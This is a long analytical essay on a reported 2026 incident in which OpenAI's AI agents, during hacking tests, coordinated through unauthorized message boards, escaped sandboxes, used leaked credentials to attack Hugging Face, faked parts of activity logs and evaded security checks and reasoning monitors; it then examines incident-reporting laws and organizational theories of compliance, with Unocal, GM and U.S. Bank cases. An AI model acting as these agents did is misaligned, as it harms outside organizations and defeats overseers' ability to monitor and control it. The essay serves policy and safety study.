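Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back to clear up questions about the data and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

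Under their agreement, the researchers answered seven questions on topics including the models involved, the agents' reasoning and the agents' attempts to conceal their actions. OpenAI limited the scope to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the sighting in late May and the later attack on its own systems. The June 27 alert and the July 4 outage fell within those dates, but the agreement barred the researchers from examining how well OpenAI had investigated or what it planned to fix. The researchers saw only one transcript from before Artifactory's rebuild.

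Jackson and Ford called the new details scary and the limits of the investigation terrifying. Their alarm is reasonable when it comes to escalation. METR supplied independent evidence about what the agents did in July, but almost everything known about how staff handled the earlier signals comes from OpenAI.

METR disclosed other weaknesses. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although METR says the unexplained cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of their reading, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

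According to METR, several people at OpenAI told the investigators that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. They said this after the break-in, so it does not show how many people knew at the time.

### Who made the decisions

Nothing in OpenAI's account shows compliance framing at work on the message board. It describes security staff making the early decisions.

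| Signal | Who handled it | How they treated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May sighting | An unnamed internal team | Not disclosed |
| June 27 alert | On-call response staff | As activity that did not require stopping the test |
| July 4 outage | Incident responders and their leaders | As an infrastructure failure, then a security incident |
| July 19 alert | Incident responders, later joined by executives and outside lawyers | As a security incident, then a company-wide emergency |

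Lawyers first appear in the account after the July 19 alert, when outside counsel joined the response with experts assisting them, including the security company CrowdStrike. Nobody has shown that a law required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in May or June, and the published record does not show that anyone checked whether one did.

This is evidence against the filtering claim, but it is limited because OpenAI wrote the account and left out nearly everything employees said to one another. If someone consulted a lawyer in May, the public would probably not know. So little is publicly known about the late May sighting that almost any explanation fits it.

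The case better supports the more general idea that categories determine what people investigate. After responders opened a security incident on July 5, they addressed the usual questions for such an incident, including how the agents got in, what they controlled and which supplier needed to know about the flaw. OpenAI does not mention any specialist in model behavior taking part. Treating the event as a security incident led responders to investigate the server well but, as far as the record shows, did not lead them to investigate the models.

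The OpenAI case also supports the idea that people can miss a real warning because of how they categorize it. In May, agents were sharing information through Artifactory and using it to reach the internet, and they relied on both abilities again in July. The category in this case came from security engineering, not compliance.

### Monitoring, deadlines and habit

OpenAI puts much of the blame on missing monitoring. The software that checks models' written reasoning was not running on the hacking tests, and the company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

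That is plausible, because the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." But OpenAI made its estimate after studying this incident, and a monitor may do worse on behavior that nobody has seen before. Fortune (2026) questions whether this kind of monitoring is an effective defense. It cites Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the investigation, who pointed out that future models may not reason in ordinary language.

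The lack of monitoring helps explain why the agents could work unnoticed from July 8, but it doesn't explain the earlier failures. A team saw the board in late May, and on June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert that people traced correctly. More alerts would have helped only if someone had responded to them differently.

OpenAI says that before the incident it was already monitoring the reasoning of models in many of its most advanced training runs. It has not disclosed whether those included the run in which probing and serious unauthorized communication increased. If they did, either the monitors missed the trend or people did not act on it.

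Deadlines may have mattered more than monitoring technology. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) first reported that executives put the release schedule ahead of two employees' warning about monitoring. The employees could name their concern, and their warning reached people with the authority to act on it. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, summarizes the story in Chinese and includes a spokesperson's reply that OpenAI takes every security concern seriously and has dedicated internal channels for reporting them. That reply does not address the employees' complaint, which was about what executives did after receiving the warning.

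According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some staff had raised concerns about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, long before these models. A long-standing security weakness would help explain why agents could get into so many systems, but would explain little about why staff let a particular test continue.

Habit may explain that decision better. The Decoder reports that an anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch them. It also cites a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get around internal restrictions. If escapes and notes were familiar, the on-call staff on June 27 may have seen the incident as another known nuisance. That would resemble the normalization of deviance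 at NASA. But the evidence is thin, because these reports are secondhand and OpenAI has not published how staff rated earlier escapes.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires that the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever the model can use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying.

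The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviors that staff must escalate, which will include unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries. It plans to specify which teams must join a response and who can pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. For training runs, it is setting thresholds for when staff must contain a problem immediately, when they must fix it during the run, and when they can leave it until the next one.

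The 30-minute rule would probably have changed the outcome on June 27 if the alert had counted as severe. Responders confirmed that the activity was real, but the test continued. Under the new rule, work can continue only if the alert was a false alarm. It is less clear whether the rule would have changed the outcome of the late May sighting. If the team found the board without an automated alert, the 30-minute clock would not have started, and the outcome would have depended on how well the new rules handle reports from employees.

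The list of behaviors would help there because it now has a category for messages from one agent to another, but it will help less with anomalies that nobody has thought to add.

Pausing tests also solves only part of the problem. After the July 4 outage, OpenAI paused several tests, fixed the server and resumed within days, and agents were soon back on the internet. The company plans to make clear who can approve a restart, but its published plan does not require that person to find out first why the models behaved as they did.

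## Reportable incident, as AI laws and company policies define it

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI publicly disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It may have had no legal duty to tell anyone. Three US states had passed laws on frontier AI incidents, but only California's was in force, and the state office that receives the reports later concluded that the attack did not qualify.

A reportable incident is an event that a law or policy requires someone to report to a regulator or a superior. The filtering claim holds that staff at AI companies sort anomalies by legal category. If they do, they would take their categories from the definitions in these laws and policies, so the exact wording matters.

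### California's four descriptions

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An event qualifies if it fits any of four descriptions.

One is unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Altering the weights or copying them out of the company counts too, but again only if someone is hurt. A thief could take the weights of the world's most capable model without causing a reportable incident of this kind. (A separate definition, for employees who report dangers, also counts damage to property.)

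Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
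- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A developer must also report losing control of a model if the loss causes death or bodily injury. The law does not define "loss of control," so it is unclear whether a model that escaped its sandbox for an hour would count, but nobody has to settle this unless someone is hurt.

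Only the remaining clause, on deception, can apply before anyone comes to harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk."

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every frontier developer has these duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report.

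The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. A developer can write it without finding out why the model behaved as it did.

### How far the evaluation exception reaches

Some news accounts made SB 53's exception for evaluations sound much broader than it is. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running." Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the law as covering a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation.

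The statute includes the exception only in its deception clause. If a model injured someone during an evaluation because its developer had lost control of it, the developer would still have to report the injury. Even for deception, the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior," where "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to get around its controls.

Researchers set traps to find out whether a model will lie to its overseers or disable its monitoring. The exception is sensible because without it, every trap that worked could lead to a report, and companies would have a reason to set fewer of them.

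ExploitGym measured whether models could hack an assigned program, so it was not a trap of that kind. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the exception arguably does not apply, since OpenAI had not designed the test to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. Inviting a model to hack is different from testing whether it will deceive its developer, even if a hacking test with the safeguards off also invites the model to break other things. The exception fits the first message board even less well, since agents started it during a training run.

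### Deception and "materially increased" risk

The attack would still have to meet the other conditions of the deception clause. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every available means to solve the task. In August, METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, and had evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web. Those findings make it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive.

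The condition about risk is harder to apply. SB 53 gives no baseline for "materially increased," so the phrase could mean more risk than before the incident, more than the developer had estimated, or more than other models pose. Arnold and Llerena consider this the most difficult condition to meet. They point out that most improvements to a model increase the damage it could do, and that an attack with limited financial loss and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

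There is a reasonable case against them. The clause requires conduct that demonstrates a risk, not actual harm. SB 53's list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the agents did both. The Next Web also reports that agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. Access like that could do far more damage than the attack did, though nobody has shown that the damage could have reached $1 billion.

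On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a reportable incident. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed accounts. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident that involves them.

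That is fair as a general point, since the state doesn't need a report each time someone at an AI company opens a phishing email. But in this case the company's own models carried out the attack, and neither statement identifies which condition for reporting it failed to meet. Engineers can learn from the statements that even an attack this large wasn't reportable, but not what would have made it reportable. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced a separate investigation.

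If the office had decided otherwise, the date of discovery would have mattered. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on July 20, so its report would have been due 15 days later, on August 4. But on-call staff had worked out on June 27 that agents were using Artifactory as a route through the company's network. If that counted as the discovery, the report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack.

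### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adopt California's four descriptions almost word for word, including the exception for evaluations. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so neither applied to the attack.

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. California's reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, while Illinois's starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York's law refers both to that moment and to a determination that an incident has occurred.

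The difference matters when a company has the logs but has not decided whether they show an incident. In California, it could argue that it has not discovered an incident yet. That argument would be weaker in Illinois and New York, because the company can have enough facts for a reasonable belief before anyone reaches a formal conclusion.

New York originally passed a broader definition. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a version in which a "safety incident" could include a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user," if the event suggested the model could cause critical harm. An attack that no human requested would have fit that wording much better, because nobody would have had to prove deception. The governor signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the broader definition never took effect.

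Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor would have grounds to ask about events that the company decided were not incidents. But the law does not require auditors to check a sample of those events, and some may review only the written procedure.

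### Europe, and duties that begin at release

The European Union's AI Act uses the term "serious incident." The definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
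- serious harm to property or the environment

Like most of California's definition, it requires harm that has already happened. But it is wider in one respect, because it counts serious property damage even below $1 billion.

Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a death within ten days and other serious incidents within 15 days. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, including the most capable models. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay."

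The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with Article 55. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. That category is much closer to the Hugging Face attack than anything in SB 53. The Code also calls for a root-cause analysis, which California, New York and Illinois do not require in incident reports.

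The duties in Article 55 begin only when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI never released the research model behind most of the attack, so The Next Web concludes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to it. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. A regulator could argue that Sol's part in the attack alone required a report, but would still have to show that copying four private code repositories caused one of the listed harms.

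AI models can harm the public before release, so duties that start at release suit them less well than products that cannot hurt the public until they are sold. Arnold and Llerena expect frontier developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. A rule that starts at release misses the period when a developer knows least about a model's behavior. It can also encourage companies to rush risk assessments just before a launch, which is one reason METR and others favor reports at regular intervals.

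California's reporting duty applies to any model above the computing threshold, even one that only the developer's own staff use. In the emergency office's view, the attack fell outside SB 53 because of what happened, not because the main model was unreleased.

| Legal test | Did the Hugging Face attack meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| California: access to weights causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
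| California: harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the known damage was far too small |
| California: loss of control causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| California: deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Arguable, but the state decided the attack did not qualify |
| New York and Illinois: the same four descriptions | Not in force until January 2027 |
| EU Article 73 | Unlikely, since it covers high-risk systems |
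| EU Article 55 | Probably not for the research model, arguable for GPT-5.6 Sol |

### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

SB 53 also gives legal force to some of the companies' own rules. A large developer must publish a safety framework that defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must comply with it. If it breaks its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The developer may rewrite the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

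These thresholds concern what a model can do, so a model may cross one without any incident. They still affect how closely people watch it, because crossing a threshold usually requires the company to add safeguards.

A dispute over one of these thresholds began in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, one level below "Critical." The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at the High level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that combined High hacking ability with the ability to work on their own for long periods, and it had concluded that this model lacked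 the second ability.

The two sides agreed on the model's level but disagreed about what OpenAI's document required. OpenAI is well placed to know what it meant, but a company should not gain much from ambiguity in a rule it wrote. SB 53 excuses some good-faith mistakes in statements about risk or compliance, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. Only a court could settle which reading was correct, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

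The Hugging Face attack raised a similar question about "Critical." Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High needs safeguards before release, while a model at Critical also needs them during development. The choice therefore matters a great deal for a research model that the company never plans to release. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

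The case for a Critical rating is that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape, chose an outside target, and ran their own commands on its servers. The case against is that they used working logins that someone had left exposed on the internet, and that one company's servers are not "many" critical systems. It is also unclear how to rate a model when about 700 agents took part in the attack and shared what they found, because a threshold for what one model can do may not fit what hundreds of copies can do together.

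OpenAI did apply the top level to another unreleased model, Astra, soon afterward. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said in August that Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it paused some internal work until it had stronger security. This shows that the threshold can slow a company's work before release. It does not settle the July question, because Astra may have been more capable than the research model.

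A promise may also be harder to enforce if it appears only in the Preparedness Framework and not in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators.

### The case for a narrow definition

California's narrow approach was partly a political compromise. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 in several ways, including its definitions, to address opponents' concerns. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local he believes the attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

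There are also practical reasons to keep a definition narrow, such as to avoid overloading officials with reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that more monitoring creates more work checking alerts. If every moderate-severity alert from OpenAI's monitor for coding agents were reportable, OpenAI would send California about 200 reports a month from that monitor alone, and officials might miss the few that mattered.

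Narrow definitions can also be clearer. People can usually establish whether someone died, but they may argue for weeks about whether a model was being deceptive. Staff who have 72 hours to decide, and may be fined if they get it wrong, benefit from a test they can apply quickly. SB 53 offers that clarity only in the parts that require injury, since its deception clause is narrow but unclear.

Cost is a common objection to broader rules. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter requirements could become a "moat" protecting established companies, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff, technology and committees. OpenAI made a similar argument to Newsom in 2025. But Kimura was talking about monitoring and safety staff throughout a model's development, which cost far more than sending the state a few sentences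 about an event. Though his argument is a good reason to be careful about new monitoring duties, it does little to justify keeping short reports rare.

### The case for a broad one

Arnold and Llerena object that current laws require a developer to report deception only if the event demonstrates increased catastrophic risk, yet officials need reports partly to find out whether it does. Other parts of the laws make an event reportable only if it involves mass harm, but the government would hear about a disaster on that scale anyway.

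One proposal would base reporting on how much an event could teach the government or the public. Reportable events could include those that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or reveal a failure of safety or security. To limit the burden, a company could send a simple notice first and a full report after dealing with the problem. The government could also let companies combine and anonymize their reports, so that a company would not suffer for finding problems in its own models.

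The Hugging Face attack would meet all three tests. The message board is a harder case, and it shows a weakness in testing whether an event was unexpected. OpenAI's models had been setting up such boards since at least May, so another one in late June may not have surprised the staff who found it. Arnold and Llerena accept that some events will matter less once people thoroughly understand them. That is reasonable if people really do understand them, but NASA's managers got used to the foam losses long before anyone had stopped them.

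A law could instead list specific behaviors, such as unauthorized messages between agents. Those would stay reportable no matter how familiar they became, but the list would leave out anything lawmakers had not thought of. Combining a list with a test for unexpected events would cover more cases than either alone. The state would then need people who could read the extra reports, and Arnold and Llerena warn that states often lack the resources and expertise to handle national security risks.

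Others want more information to reach the government or the public. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants the law to make companies publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, Singer and colleagues (2026) conclude that California will need to ensure that companies report enough information on serious incidents.

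### What OpenAI asked California to change

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the request. Developers would have to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

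Neither part would change what a company must report. OpenAI also proposed defining "serious incidents" narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would meet that definition. The message board would not, unless someone could show that it was leading toward an attack on an outsider. The agents' takeover of Artifactory would not either, because it happened on OpenAI's own network.

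The proposal could still have helped in July, because it would have required the general kind of monitoring that OpenAI believes would have warned of the attack. But it would have helped less with the signals in May and June, when people already knew about the behavior and let it continue.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed OpenAI's request because many policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. But he found the company's line about supporting SB 53 "a little funny," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The article also says the legislative session had only days left, so it was unclear whether lawmakers could pass the changes in time.

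OpenAI has since also asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and says it will keep supporting state bills until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

California has little room to change what counts as an incident without a new bill. A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. The law does require an annual review of the definitions that determine which models and companies it covers ("frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer"). But the review does not have to consider which events count as critical safety incidents.

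### Reports filed so far

Outsiders have little way of knowing whether companies have reported any incidents under SB 53. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

The law limits what the public can find out. Incident reports and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report can include only anonymized and combined information. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

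A low count of reported incidents in California could mean that few serious incidents happened, that companies failed to report them, or that the definition left them out. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the unauthorized access by Anthropic's and Meta's models or the German website incident either. The state's first annual report could therefore list no incidents for a year in which models from three companies broke into outside systems.

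## Compliance framing, and whether it narrows or widens what is investigated

OpenAI spent weeks investigating the Hugging Face attack, even though California's emergency office concluded that the attack was not reportable. So staff can investigate an event that no law requires them to report. But this attack had a victim, which had already brought in the FBI, while nobody outside the company is asking about most anomalies. The third premise of the filtering claim is that legal and compliance categories determine which of these anomalies staff investigate, as well as which ones the company reports.

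Two scholars, Lauren Edelman and Michael Power, have developed theories of how organizations respond to rules that suggest how this could happen.

### Edelman on procedures that come to count as compliance

In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman, a sociologist of law, examines how American employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work but does not spell out what an employer must do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap by recommending measures a court could see, such as a written policy, a grievance procedure or an equal opportunity office. Employers copied these measures from one another, and judges eventually began to treat having them as evidence of fair treatment, often without checking whether they worked. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because the organizations that a law regulates help determine what it means.

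Edelman does not claim that the procedures are always empty. Some of them change how an employer behaves as well as how it looks.

Her work on complaints bears more directly on what people investigate. For *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints for employers. The handlers tended to recast the complaints as ordinary management problems, such as personality clashes. A handler who sees a personality clash between a worker and a supervisor might move one of them to another team, and would have little reason to check how the supervisor had treated other workers.

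AI developers are in a similar position to the employers Edelman studied, because SB 53 makes the large ones follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. Her theory would predict disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI defended its interpretation of a rule it had written. The theory is less useful for predicting whether a researcher who sees something odd in a transcript will keep reading.

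### Power on managing the risk of blame

Power, a professor of accounting, focuses more on the motives of the people doing the work. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he distinguishes the primary risks that experts are trained to handle from secondary risks to their own reputations. For a surgeon, the primary risk is that the patient dies, and the secondary risk is that an inquiry blames the surgeon. Power argues that as outsiders demand more accountability, experts put more of their effort into managing the secondary risk, giving guarded opinions and keeping records they can use to defend themselves later.

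The same action often reduces both the risk of harm and the risk of blame. A surgeon who orders an extra scan, for example, protects the patient and has something to show an inquiry. But when looking harder would turn up a problem that staff can't fix, it would also create a record that they knew about it. This gives anyone who mainly fears blame a reason not to look.

Power's book is an essay with examples and does not measure how often this happens. His theory is also easy to apply to almost any failure after the fact, since nearly everyone at work wants to avoid blame. The best evidence for it would be a record of people giving up a source of information because of what they were learning from it, and one bank left such a record.

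### A leak that was part of the job

For 38 years, corroded pipes leaked diluent at Unocal's oil field in the Guadalupe Dunes, on the central coast of California. Diluent is a thinner, similar to kerosene, used on the region's heavy crude. Beamish (2001), in *Environmental Hazard and Institutional Betrayal*, puts the total at up to 20 million gallons, while the California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Guadalupe Oil Field* gives an estimate of 12 million. Both figures are larger than the usual estimate for the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, about 11 million gallons.

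Workers, some visiting regulators and people who used the beach knew about the leaks. According to the publisher's summary of Beamish's *Silent Spill* (2002), the leak became troubling only when people could no longer regard the sight and smell of petroleum as normal. Workers saw it as a routine part of the business. Lounsbury (2003), in a review of the book, adds that workers thought that if the spill was a problem at all, reporting it was management's responsibility.

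The law required Unocal to report any spill above a small amount. That rule is easy to apply to a burst pipe, which loses a lot of oil on a particular day. It is harder to apply to dozens of slow leaks, because no one sees the total pass the limit. Someone who treats each leak as a minor repair also has no reason to add them up, so calling the leaks routine discouraged people from asking how much diluent had been lost in total. One activist told Beamish about a young man who asked at a public hearing whether Unocal kept records of what flowed through its pipes. Such records could have revealed the loss without any digging.

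The routine label explains only the earlier years. In *Accumulating trouble* (2000), Beamish describes a later stage in which workers understood that the leak could shut the field down and kept quiet together, which he calls a culture of silence. Managers even lied to the authorities. A worker finally reported the spill in February 1990, and in 1992 a second whistleblower told investigators where to find documents about the cover-up.

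Beamish reconstructed the workers' views from limited testimony. Only four of the people he formally interviewed for the 2001 article had worked at the field, though he also had transcripts of three interviews with other oil workers from the region.

### "Customer convenience" at General Motors

In November 2004, General Motors (GM) staff opened a problem report on the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch and classified the problem as a non-safety issue. The switch turned so easily that a driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move the key out of the "Run" position while the car was moving. The engine would then stop, and the driver would lose power steering and power brakes. Staff considered this a matter of "customer convenience," according to a passage from GM's internal investigation quoted by GM Authority (2014).

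GM staff knew about the stalls but reasoned that a driver could steer a stalled car to the side of the road. According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, one of the car's quality managers had experienced a stall in a moving Cobalt and still considered the problem an inconvenience.

A company has to fix a safety defect, but it can decide that an inconvenience is too expensive to fix. Because the switch problem had been labeled an inconvenience, several committees debated which repairs were worth the money. By March 2005, engineers were presenting two "best solutions," neither of which improved the switch. According to Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch*, GM had also sent dealers a notice that February asking them to tell customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains.

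When the key left "Run," the airbags also stopped working, so a driver whose car stalled and then crashed had no airbag. The engineers did not work this out, which Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, called amazing. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told senators that the engineers concentrated on cost because they did not understand that the problem was a safety defect. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports his conclusion that the decision not to call it a safety defect directly affected how urgently people worked on it. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

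An advocacy group, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), accused Valukas of constructing a corporate defense against criminal charges. Its best evidence was that on May 26, 2004, six months before the Cobalt report, GM's own recall committee agreed to recall two other models because they could stall. GM told its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that this was a safety defect, so it had already applied that label to stalling cars. Valukas may still be right about what the Cobalt engineers believed, since people in one part of a large company often do not know what another part has decided.

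The group also described how GM met a reporting duty without learning much from it. Carmakers must send NHTSA regular reports of deaths and injuries that may involve a defect, and GM filed 2,039 of them on the cars it eventually recalled. From 2004 to 2007, 19 of the reports concerned deaths and listed parts that the group considers likely to be associated with the switch. NHTSA asked GM for the records behind 17 of these, and GM sent them. Staff at both organizations therefore handled evidence about the fatal crashes years before the recall. A report does not prove that the switch caused a particular death, but an investigator would want to start with a set of such reports.

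Later delays had other causes. In 2006, the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version without changing its part number, and he later told GM's investigators that he had never changed the switch. They could not understand why the older cars had a much worse record. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), the chairman said that an investigator for the family of a woman who died in a Cobalt had found the answer by taking two switches apart and comparing them, which GM had not done in more than seven years.

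GM then took another ten months to recall the Cobalt. According to the summary *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, GM later admitted that it had not disclosed the defect to NHTSA or the public from the spring of 2012 to about February 2014. In the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, the transportation secretary accused the company of actively hiding the truth. Misclassification is a good explanation for GM's conduct in 2004 and 2005, but it doesn't explain 2013 well.

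GM also paid a $35 million civil penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) for reporting the defect late. A carmaker has five working days to report a defect after determining that it affects safety. Staff who sincerely believe that a fault is only an inconvenience see no deadline to meet. Valukas did not find that the engineers called the fault an inconvenience for this reason, but the rule gives companies an incentive to classify faults that way.

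### Alerts that nobody read

Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department. Most use software to flag odd transactions, and staff investigate the alerts. U.S. Bank set its software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The bank ran 22 automated searches and capped the six that produced the most alerts.

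The bank set the caps according to the size of its staff. In 2012, it had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. One employee wrote that the number of alerts staff handled was "based solely on staffing levels," and that this was a risk. Another rule stopped the software from producing a new alert on an account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked.

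For five years the bank also tested its own caps. Staff investigated a sample of transactions that fell just below the cutoff, which they would normally have ignored. If the cutoff had been in the right place, they would have found little. In November 2011, they concluded that, on average, half the transactions sampled over the previous year had led to a report to the government. Some employees wanted to investigate more alerts, but the bank stopped the test in April 2012.

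FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped the test because the results showed that the bank was failing to fix a continuing problem. This is the kind of evidence needed to support Power's theory. The test produced information about money laundering, but every result was also evidence against the managers who had seen it. The chief compliance officer later removed references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive. In a 2013 memo, the head of the anti-money-laundering program described an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

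The bank also illustrates Edelman's idea of a procedure that exists to be seen. The regulator had told the bank to get an independent check of its monitoring software. The manager in charge of the software wrote the review himself and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that signing would not be a claim to have validated anything. However, the regulator did not accept the bank's in-house checks as independent, so the final step in Edelman's theory, in which officials defer to the procedure, did not happen.

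After regulators intervened, the bank went back over several six-month periods and generated more than 24,000 alerts on transactions it had never reviewed. It then filed 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million. FinCEN set separate penalties of $185 million for the bank and $450,000 for its former chief operational risk officer.

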